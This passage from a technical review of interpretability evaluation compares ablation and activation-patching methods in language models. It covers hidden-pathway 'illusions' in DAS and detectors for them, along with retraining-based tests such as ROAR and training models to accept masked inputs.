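| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
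| Names, Qwen-2.5 (0.5B) | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 (0.5B) | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Counterfactual ablation also did better than mean ablation in every comparison on the larger Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models, for which optimal ablation took too long to run. But the benchmark uses counterfactual ablation to grade all the circuits, so circuits found with it had an advantage, as Mueller and colleagues note.

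One of their tests avoids this. They trained a small network to perform the name task with a circuit they had specified in advance, then measured how well each search recovered the circuit's connections, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and counterfactual ablation 0.73. The differences are small and come from one artificial network, but they don't suggest that the method that scored best on the main benchmark is better at finding the true circuit.

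### Zero and mean ablation on newer models

Replacing units with zero or with their mean has similar effects in many recent models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both methods to ablate the 1% of units most closely linked to each of a set of grammatical rules. The accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, the units' means were close to zero, so the two methods inserted almost the same number. GPT-2's means were often far from zero.

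*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found similar agreement for whole circuits in five Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models. Across six tasks, the accuracy drops correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of single neurons. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between samples.

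This agreement is weak evidence that either ablation method is accurate. If a component's mean is almost zero, the two methods do nearly the same thing and share any off-distribution error. The agreement also doesn't show that the analyst tested the right components. Li and Subramani used two search methods, and on a scale from 0 to 1 their circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. With one of the search methods, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, and ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own.

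Zero ablation and mean ablation can also lead to different conclusions about single heads in Gemma-2-2B. One direction in layer 12 becomes active when a word or phrase repeats. Setting head 3 of that layer to zero cut the direction's activity by 57%, far more than zeroing any other head tested, which suggests that head 3 is its source. But setting head 3 to its mean raised the activity by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation was a 14% rise from head 2, which had almost no effect when zeroed. These results cover one direction in one layer, measured on artificial sequences, so they don't show how often such reversals happen.

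The effects of zero and mean ablation are more like each other than like those of resampling. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced randomly chosen neurons inside the attention heads of four models. They also tried "peak ablation", which sets a neuron to its most common value, on the theory that many neurons rest at a default value until something relevant appears. Replacing half of these neurons in Mistral 7B lowered its next-token accuracy from 60.1% to 51.3% with the peak, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. Resampled values lowered it to between 17.9% and 27.0%.

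Every constant removes the same information, so the small differences among the first three must come from how much each value disrupts the rest of the network. The much larger damage from resampling is probably greater than ordinary resampling would cause, because Pochinkov and colleagues took the values from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text instead of normal documents. The ranking did not always hold. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, values from random tokens gave the lowest loss once 90% of the neurons had been replaced.

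### Self-repair

All these scores can miss a component if another component takes over its work. Researchers call this self-repair when later components compensate for the ablated one. The third module in Chan and colleagues' example does this because of dropout, but Pochinkov and colleagues note that redundancy is common even in transformers trained without dropout.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the correct name's lead, and a later backup head adds 3 only if the first head outputs zero. Zeroing the first head activates the backup, so the lead stays at 3 and the measured importance is 0. If the analyst instead replaces the first head's output with its output on a sentence with the opposite answer, the head contributes −3. The backup stays inactive because that output isn't zero, so the lead falls from 3 to −3 and the measured importance is 6. The head's actual contribution on the original input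 was 3.

An analyst can recover the 3 by zeroing the first head while holding the backup at its original output of zero. This measures the head's direct effect on the answer, but it puts the network in a state it would not reach by itself, with both heads outputting zero. The score of 0 is still correct if the question is whether the network can work without the head.

Some compensation can happen without a backup head. GPT-2 and similar models rescale each token's list of numbers before a head or block uses it. In a simplified version that divides the list by its Euclidean length, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If an ablation removes the 3, (0, 4) becomes (0, 1), so the remaining signal is 1 instead of 0.8, an increase of a quarter. Later layers can then respond more strongly to it, which may offset part of the loss.

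Redundancy also makes circuits hard to identify. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the copying task, using a search that removes connections one at a time when doing so does little harm. If two connections can replace each other, the search can remove either one but not both, and a small difference in the inputs may determine which one it keeps. The circuits for common and rare words looked different but worked about equally well on one another's words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

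Ablating components in pairs would expose a backup that single ablations miss. GPT-2 small has 12,090 pairs of heads and blocks, which is manageable, but a task with two backups would require testing groups of three, and there are more than 600,000 of those.

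## Interventions that give the right answer through the wrong mechanism

Ablation measures the damage from losing a component, but researchers often want to establish something more specific, such as whether one direction in a layer records if a noun is singular or plural. They test this with activation patching by predicting how a patch will change the output. Suppose a language model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are". An analyst patches in one internal value from a run on "The key near the cabinet" and checks whether the model now prefers "is". A successful prediction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the patched state may be off-distribution, and the network may then reach the predicted answer through a hidden pathway, a computation it never uses on natural inputs.

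### Mixing two natural states

Like resampling, a patch can combine values that never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with natural states that fill a disc of radius r. Two of them, (r, 0) and (0, r), lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

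√(r² + r²) = √2 × r ≈ 1.41r

These two points are an extreme case. If the natural states fill the disc evenly and the analyst picks two of them at random, the patched state lands outside the disc about 9% of the time. Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates always stays within the natural region only if that region contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. A rectangle with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition, but the lender's records of employment and payslips don't, because two of the four combinations are missing.

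They then measured the effect of three methods on language models with seven or eight billion parameters. Mean-difference patching takes a state from one group of inputs, subtracts that group's average state and adds another group's. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds a state, with some error, by combining a few directions from a long list. The third method, a version of distributed alignment search, learns the direction to patch. For each method they computed the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the natural states would have to move to become the altered ones. All three distances were larger than those between comparable sets of natural states. They point out that this alone does not make the methods' findings wrong.

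### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call the departure from natural states "divergence", and consider it harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it. Suppose the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0. Then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the rest of the network computes exactly what it would have computed without v. Divergence can also be harmless when a later layer uses only the sign of a value, since a patch may then change the size of the value without affecting the output.

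Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway and the analyst takes the result as evidence about the network's normal operation. In a small example, a network sorts states of four numbers into classes A and B by adding up three hidden units. A positive total means A. The third unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit's activation is zero for all four. To turn B into A, the analyst adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates the third unit at 0.5 and leaves the other two at zero. The network outputs A, as predicted, but only because of a unit that no natural state activates. The second B state also changes to A, but through the first unit, which the natural state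 (1, 0, 1, 0) also activates. An analyst who looked only at the outputs would count both interventions as equally successful.

A patch can also have effects that the test doesn't reveal. In an extension of the example, the patched state gives the expected answer until a separate context signal rises above 0.75, and then switches to a third class. In natural runs, that switch never happens while the signal is below 1. An analyst would have to test every context to rule out such effects.

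### A direction made of two useless parts

Networks often seem to represent a piece of information as a direction, so analysts may want to patch only along that direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and p is a state's position along it, then

patched state = target state + (p of source − p of target) × v

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the direction v. It keeps the network's weights fixed, patches along v for many pairs of inputs, and adjusts v by gradient descent to make the outputs match the predicted ones as often as possible. The score is the share of new pairs for which the output matches the prediction. Like the search for the constant in optimal ablation, this search favours whatever gives the desired output, including values the network never produces by itself.

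Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how v can succeed by combining two parts that are useless on their own. One part varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The other would affect the output but never varies. Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

x → (x, 0, x) → 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

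The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is zero in every natural run, so h₃ alone determines the output in those runs. Suppose the target input is 1, the source input is 5, and we patch along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally. The states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5) differ along this direction because of h₁, and the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The result is (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced h₃. No input produces this state, because it has h₂ = 2.

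Transformers can contain many such directions. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS in the layer 8 block to look for a direction that records which of two names comes first in a sentence. Earlier research had found that this block contributes almost nothing to predicting the correct name. For comparison, they repeated the search in the last token's list of numbers just after layer 8. They measured the percentage of the correct name's lead over the wrong one that each patch removed. Above 100%, the model scores the wrong name higher on average, which is the patch's intended effect.

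| Where they patched | Along the learned direction | Along the direction without its ignored part | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of the MLP block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| The token's list of numbers | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

For the list, the ignored part is what three attention heads known to copy the name cannot read. In the MLP block, most of the effect depends on activity that cannot influence anything in a natural run, and patching all the neurons at once slightly strengthens the right answer. In the list, the three figures are similar, as expected if the model really uses that direction.

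They also replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A random block has learned nothing, so finding such a direction in the trained block is poor evidence about what training put there. They expect such directions to exist in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components, whether or not the block takes part in the communication.

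### The reply from the authors of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that these directions will be common in MLP blocks. They object to the word "illusion" because they regard the directions as simply facts about the geometry of the network's states.

They also argue that removing the ignored part of a direction is a bad test. In the three-unit network, they apply the test to h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Part of h₃ is ignored too, because the output ignores some combinations of h₂ and h₃. Without that part, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, not to 5. But this calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than 1, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. With the length restored, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the misleading direction,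 so the test cannot distinguish the two here. This is because the network's output depends on only one direction, and removing the ignored part of either candidate leaves only that direction. GPT-2's blocks write 768 numbers, so the toy network gives little reason to accept or reject the test there.

Wu and colleagues' doubts about the GPT-2 evidence are more convincing. The patch in the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Measuring the effect by the right name's lead over the wrong one can make a small effect look large. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the patch has removed about half the lead, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions for facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may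 have learned only to produce that one answer.

The name experiment is less open to this last criticism, because Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names and sentences. They defend the measure by arguing that several components usually share a task, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer. Nobody knew which ordinary patching successes depended on hidden pathways, so neither side could say how often this happens.

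### Planting pathways to test the detectors

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by building the hidden pathways themselves and adding them to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit responds to one direction in a later layer and switches on only when activity along that direction exceeds its highest value on any test prompt. The models' answers therefore stay the same until an intervention pushes the state past that threshold.

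The experiments used two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" and choosing "he" or "she" after sentences such as "The king from Paris said that". They included 1,405,500 interventions across 928 combinations of model, task, layer and pathway, using full patches, mean-difference patches and several forms of DAS. After each success, the model was run again with the planted units switched off. If the answer changed back, the success had come through the wrong mechanism.

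Some pathways consisted of new units. Others drove either one existing neuron or 64 of them outside the usual range. The hardest kind to detect spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its usual range, so only the combination was unusual, like having a job but no payslip in the earlier example.

Liu and Chen compared detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For example, if two wrong-mechanism successes score 1 and 3 and two genuine ones score 2 and 4, the wrong-mechanism success scores higher in only one of the four possible pairs (3 and 2), so the AUROC is 0.25. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give genuine successes higher suspicion scores.

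Three of the detectors measure how far the patched state is from natural ones. The first measures the distance to the nearest natural state. The second, local PCA, fits a flat surface through the 30 nearest natural states and measures the distance to that surface. The third, Mahalanobis distance, measures the distance from the average natural state, giving more weight to directions in which natural states vary little.

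Their own detector looks at the later layers instead. It has three steps:

1. For each later MLP neuron, record the range of its values at the last token in natural runs that gave the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Repeat the patched run, forcing every such neuron to stay within its range.
3. Compute the share of a typical lead that this removes:

score = max(0, lead of the chosen answer before clamping − its lead after clamping) / median lead in natural runs

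A patch that reduces to harmless divergence scores zero, because the later neurons never leave their ranges. If a patched run has a lead of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the median natural lead is 3, the score is 1. A variant first moves each layer's activity towards the nearest natural activity, which can also affect unusual combinations of ordinary values. The ranges below cover the four models:

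| Detector | Gender, neurons leave their range | Gender, neurons stay in range | Verb, neurons leave their range | Verb, neurons stay in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour and local PCA | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.32–0.73 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Clamping after moving towards natural activity | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

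On the gender task, nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances scored below chance for every model and every kind of pathway. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger one. Reversing the scores would not give a usable detector, because they were close to chance on the verb task in the Pythia models. Distance did better, at 0.53 to 0.84, when Liu and Chen included failed interventions and looked for any decision in which the pathway contributed more than half of the lead. That result is less relevant in practice because analysts draw their conclusions from successful interventions.

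The clamping test's scores of 0.82 to 1.00 are partly a result of how the labels were produced. When a pathway consists of new units, whose natural range is zero, clamping switches them off, which is nearly the same operation that produced the labels. Liu and Chen therefore treat the pathways that stay in range as the informative case, but the results for those pathways were unreliable. On the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B, no detector was reliably better than guessing.

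Results also varied a good deal between runs, so averages over many configurations are a better guide than any single run. In a repeat of one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the clamping test's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

### How DAS finds the pathways, and whether a penalty helps

DAS often used the planted pathways instead of the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen trained it on the gender task in models whose planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, and 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. On the verb task, the share was 7% or less in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

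Another test prevented the search from using the direction DAS had found in the original model or the 32 main directions of variation. If those directions contain the genuine signal, the search should fail. On the gender task, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, and at least three quarters of these successes depended mainly on planted pathways.

One possible repair is to penalise unnatural states while training DAS. Grant and colleagues compare each patched state with the average of natural states that have the properties it is supposed to have. For a patch meant to make a noun singular, these would be states from comparable sentences with singular nouns. They then add

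penalty = ½ × squared distance − ½ × cosine of the angle between the two states

to the training loss, multiplied by an adjustable weight. The penalty changes only what DAS learns, because the network's weights stay fixed. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a light penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty used on its own cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. The result also transferred better to classes that were spaced differently from those in training.

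This penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance does not rule out a hidden pathway. The planted pathways that worked through small changes support this warning.

Liu and Chen applied their penalty to the activity of later layers instead. On the gender task in GPT-2, it reduced the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on out-of-range pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still used the planted pathways, because the genuine directions were unavailable and the search had few alternatives. They did not test the penalty on the larger models.

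### Networks without planted pathways

An unmodified network has no labels to check against, so Liu and Chen counted the successes for which clamping removed more than a typical natural lead (a score above 1). With full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1 in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B.

Restricted DAS gave a different result in one model. In Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1 when the search excluded the direction DAS had found and only one main direction of variation. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on the verb task scored above 1 (49 of 154 with one main direction excluded, 47 of 155 with four). All of these involved patches at the last token in layer 20, and the search succeeded on only 6% of examples overall.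 Liu and Chen call these high-scoring successes candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, because later layers may react to the clamping and exaggerate the loss.

The 0.8% figure is reassuring only about pathways that push neurons out of their range. In the models with planted pathways, the same cut-off caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention heads or other tokens. Such pathways could be common in ordinary networks without affecting the figure.

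### Distance as a warning sign

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. The library flags a patched value as off-distribution if its Mahalanobis distance from natural values exceeds 2. It then labels the divergence harmless if the patch changes the score by less than 10% of the original score difference between the two answers being compared, and pernicious otherwise.

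The cut-off of 2 seems far too low. Under Nadaf's formula, the average squared distance of natural values equals the number of dimensions. Components in Nadaf's test models output 4,096 numbers, so a typical natural value would lie at a distance of about 64. Unless the code rescales the distance, the library would flag practically everything. The label would then depend only on the size of the effect, and a component that the model relies on would count as pernicious.

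A higher cut-off would not solve the problem, because wrong-mechanism successes can lie closer to natural states than genuine ones. In the planted models, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, and an analyst with an unmodified network cannot tell which end of that range applies. Nadaf describes the feature as "a partial mitigation, not a solution".

### Control and mechanism

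A successful patch shows that changing the state in this way changes the output, which may be enough for someone who wants to steer or edit a model. Makelov and colleagues examined ROME, a method that rewrites part of one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer, such as Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. In a wide range of layers in GPT-2 XL, they could closely imitate the edit by changing the state along a single direction. The effect nearly disappeared when they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the block's output. The edit still works, but its success is not evidence that the block stored the original fact. This may explain why other researchers had found that such edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

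A claim about the network's own mechanism needs further checks. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for a direction in the residual stream rather than inside an MLP block, because everything that earlier layers have added for a token passes through its residual stream. If a direction inside a block seems important but patching the whole block does nothing, the analyst should suspect a hidden pathway, although two parts of the block could also be cancelling each other out. The patch must also work on new inputs, but this test would not reveal a pathway that the patch activates every time.

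The clamping test adds a different kind of evidence by checking whether the decision depends on activity that does not appear in natural runs with the same answer. If clamping does not change the answer, the analyst can largely rule out pathways that need single MLP neurons to leave their normal range at the last token. No available test is reliable for pathways that use ordinary values in unusual combinations. An analyst whose results pass every check on the verb task can say that a direction controls the choice between "is" and "are" on the tested prompts, and has some evidence, but no proof, that the model normally makes the choice that way.

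## Retraining the model or training it to accept missing inputs

The repairs discussed so far mostly leave the trained model as it is. An analyst can instead train a new model without the tested feature, or train the model on inputs with parts missing so that a removed feature is not unusual. Both methods reduce off-distribution error, but the analyst may end up explaining a model that is not used in practice.

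### Training again without the feature

The simplest version is leave-one-covariate-out ("covariate" means feature). The analyst deletes a column, trains a new model on the remaining columns, and subtracts the original model's average loss from the new model's. The analyst uses only real cases to train and test both models.

Hooker and Mentch also describe permute-and-relearn, in which the analyst shuffles a feature's column and trains a new model on the shuffled data. The new model learns to treat the column as noise. Keeping the column gives the new model the same number of inputs as the original, which makes the two easier to compare statistically.

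In the Gaussian example used earlier, two features have variance s² and correlation r, and a linear model gives the first feature the coefficient b. Deleting that feature raises the average squared error by

leave-one-covariate-out importance = b²s²(1 − r²)

because the new model recovers whatever the second feature predicts about the first and loses the rest. This is half the conditional importance, since conditional sampling also inserts a random value. Hooker and Mentch's theorem puts the permute-and-relearn score at twice the leave-one-covariate-out score. That looks like a slip, because a retrained linear model gives the shuffled column a coefficient close to zero and predicts almost as if the column were gone. The ranking of features is the same either way. In their ten-feature simulation, the retraining scores and the conditional score gave much the same order for linear models, forests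 and neural networks, and all of them moved the correlated pair down.

In the payslip example, retraining without employment does not reduce performance, whichever of the four models the lender has. Permute-and-relearn shows why the score reveals so little about the lender's own model. Once the analyst scrambles employment, all four combinations of employment and payslip values occur in the training records, and the label always equals the payslip value. Only model P fits these records, so even a lender whose model reads only employment would get a retrained model that ignores employment, and a score of zero. From this score, the lender can conclude that it could stop collecting employment data, but an applicant whom the current model has refused for lack of a job learns nothing.

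Retraining is also slow. Testing each feature in a table of 20 requires 20 new models, or 100 if the analyst repeats each training five times to average out random variation between runs. Hooker and Mentch suggest also removing pairs of features and retraining, to measure what correlated features contribute together. Testing every pair would require another 190 models. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, retraining once per pixel would take 50,176 runs.

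### Remove and retrain

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) makes retraining feasible for images by removing many pixels at once. It grades explanation methods and does not score individual features. Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, set out the procedure (this is a different Hooker from Mentch's co-author):

1. Train a network and use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
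2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image, for example 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with other shares, and compare the results with those for pixels removed at random.

As in the BASED-XAI experiments, a faster fall than under random removal counts in the explanation method's favour.

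A test without retraining can mislead badly, as the results for random removal show. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs classified 76.68% of the test photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. Networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for that accuracy, so lost information cannot explain most of the first network's drop.

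The ranking of explanation methods changed too. Integrated gradients and two other popular methods appeared to work without retraining, but with retraining they did no better than random removal and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of an explanation, did much better. The study used 1,350 training runs, five for each combination of 18 pixel rankings, five shares of removed pixels and three image collections.

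Sara Hooker and her colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, four of which they counted as informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the other 12. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone. They took this as evidence that the early fall didn't reflect a loss of information.

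Their formula for the data allows another reading, because all 16 features share a source of noise much stronger than the signal. A linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore probably depended on those 12 features, and removing them did real harm. The retrained models could cancel the noise using only the four remaining features. In this example, ROAR measured what the remaining data could supply, while the test without retraining came closer to measuring what the original model used.

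Sara Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanations. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have held the same information. In the payslip example, the employment and payslip columns hold the same information. A correct explanation of model E ranks employment first and a wrong one ranks the payslip first, but removing either column alone leaves a retrained model with perfect accuracy, so ROAR would give both explanations the same grade.

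*GANMEX* (2020), which uses ROAR for some of its own tests, describes it as more of an indicator of whether an explanation method finds the key features of the dataset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still counts ROAR among the more defensible tests of explanations, because it controls explicitly for the change in distribution. Both assessments seem fair, since retraining does provide this control but makes the test about the data rather than the model.

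### Holes that carry information

Retraining creates a new problem when the shape of the removed region reveals the correct label. Suppose that an explanation method marks exactly the pixels of a bird, and the analyst fills them with grey. This leaves a grey hole in the shape of the bird, and the retrained network can learn to recognise species by their outlines. Its accuracy then stays high, and the explanation scores poorly because it marked the bird so precisely.

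*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates the information in the remaining pixel values from that in the shape of the removed region. Its method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills the region with noisy estimates based on nearby pixels, which makes the outline harder to detect. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another variant, EVAL-X, which trains a single grading model on images with half of the pixels hidden at random. This avoids many training runs, but the grading model is still not the model being explained.

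The shape of the holes also matters when it reveals nothing about the class. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a paper they revised for a 2026 workshop, compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs without any reference to a network. One removed pixels scattered at random and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. These were the accuracies after retraining:

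| Share of the image removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Under ROAR, the rectangle counts as a far better explanation than the scattered pixels, although neither explains anything. This is because a rectangle can cover the whole bird, while a network can predict scattered missing pixels from their neighbours.

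An explanation method can therefore improve its grade by marking compact regions. Song and colleagues blurred the pixel scores from a range of methods before choosing which pixels to remove. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it cannot add information about how the network decides. It still improved the ROAR grade in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD grade in 78 of 81. Among the unblurred methods, a measure of how sharply the scores changed from pixel to pixel accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy after retraining.

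This weakens the original ROAR results somewhat. The two best-scoring methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, tended to remove whole objects, while the lower-scoring methods removed pixels that were more scattered. Part of the difference in scores may have come from the shape of the removed regions. Removing a random rectangle would be a more demanding comparison than removing random pixels. Song and colleagues would keep ROAR but recommend reporting how blurry each explanation is alongside its score.

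### Making removal familiar

ROAR trains a new network for every test. Hase and colleagues wanted to test a particular model's explanations one case at a time, so they trained a single model to handle removed words. They first compared five ways of removing a word from the input of a language model:

- replace it with the mask token, a placeholder that the model met in its original training
- set the numbers that represent it to zero
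- delete it, which shortens the text
- block the model's attention to it, so that no other word can draw on it
- have a second language model propose words for the gap, and average the predictions over them

They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa to judge the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), and ten more of each to decide whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. The removed words were the same for each method, so they took differences in accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered text was to the model.

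The mask token and blocked attention did best. For BERT on the film reviews, zeros were up to 10.45 percentage points worse than the mask token. For RoBERTa on the same task, deleting words was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention. Words proposed by a second model were often more than 10 points worse than the best method, surprisingly, since they should produce the most natural text. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how familiar an input is to the model. If the second model replaces "dull" with "charming", the review reads naturally but suggests the wrong answer, an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

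Hase and colleagues use a fix they call Counterfactual Training, which adds a second copy of every training example with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. It raised accuracy on texts with removed words by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the methods of removing words that they tried. They did not try replacing the removed words with proposed ones because of the computation required.

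The training also changed explanations' scores. One common score measures how far the model's confidence falls when the analyst removes the words that an explanation marks as important. On questions about short passages (the BoolQ dataset), explanations found by random search scored 55.78 for the ordinary model and 31.62 for the retrained one. Hase and colleagues attribute such gaps to off-distribution behaviour, because removals that push confidence to an extreme are easier to find for an ordinary model. The score may also have fallen because the retrained model learned to make better use of the remaining words. Hase and colleagues do not claim that their training removes all influence of the random seed.

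In the payslip example, suppose the lender adds copies of each record with employment, the payslip or both marked as missing. The model now has to predict repayment from a payslip alone and from a job alone. This rules out Model E, which cannot do both. Removing employment from the new model causes no errors, and this result is free of off-distribution error because the model was trained on such inputs. But the new model may still use only employment when it has both values and use the payslip only when employment is missing, much like the backup heads described earlier. The training also still does not determine the model's output for an employed person who has no payslip.

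### Using the trained model

Explanations of the new model do not apply to the lender's decisions if the lender keeps its old model, but they do if it puts the new one into use. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, require that analysts test the same model that people deploy. They criticise ROAR for failing this requirement, needing a lot of computation and leaking the answer.

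They leave half of each training batch complete and, in the rest, hide a random share of each text's words, anywhere from none to all. They tested RoBERTa models on 16 classification datasets and found no loss of accuracy on complete texts. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger model sometimes failed to converge on two artificial tasks.

A simple check is to hide every word, so that the input shows only the length of the text. The model should still do at least as well as always guessing the most common answer. Models with ordinary training did worse than that, unlike models trained with hidden words.

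They also checked whether the altered texts were in-distribution for the model, since explanations hide particular words whereas training hides random ones. They recorded the model's internal values on held-out texts with randomly hidden words, then tested whether the values on texts altered according to an explanation could plausibly come from the same distribution. Only models trained with hidden words passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the altered texts are in-distribution, only that the test found no difference, but earlier work on retraining had not checked at all.

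Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the idea to a model's whole training. They call a removal test valid only if the model was trained on the kind of altered input that the test creates. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters and learns by reconstructing texts in which a placeholder replaces random tokens. The placeholder is therefore part of the training data from the start, and the analyst tests the same model that users run. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison does not isolate the effect of training with hidden tokens, because the model also has a special layer of human-readable concepts and generates text in a different way from most language models.

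A model can accept missing inputs without having learned how to handle them. On two tabular medical datasets, Sridhar and colleagues found that using XGBoost's built-in support for missing values shifted its predictions further towards particular classes than making no correction did. When a split depends on a missing value, XGBoost follows a default branch, and training data with few missing values provide little basis for choosing that branch.

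Training on inputs with half the features removed worked better, though unevenly. On their measure of drift, where zero means none, the trained models scored 0.0007 for brain scans and about 0.006 for three medical tables, but 0.15 and 0.17 for two sets of medical exam questions. Sridhar and colleagues object that such training takes a lot of computing and engineering, and that customers who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot do it.

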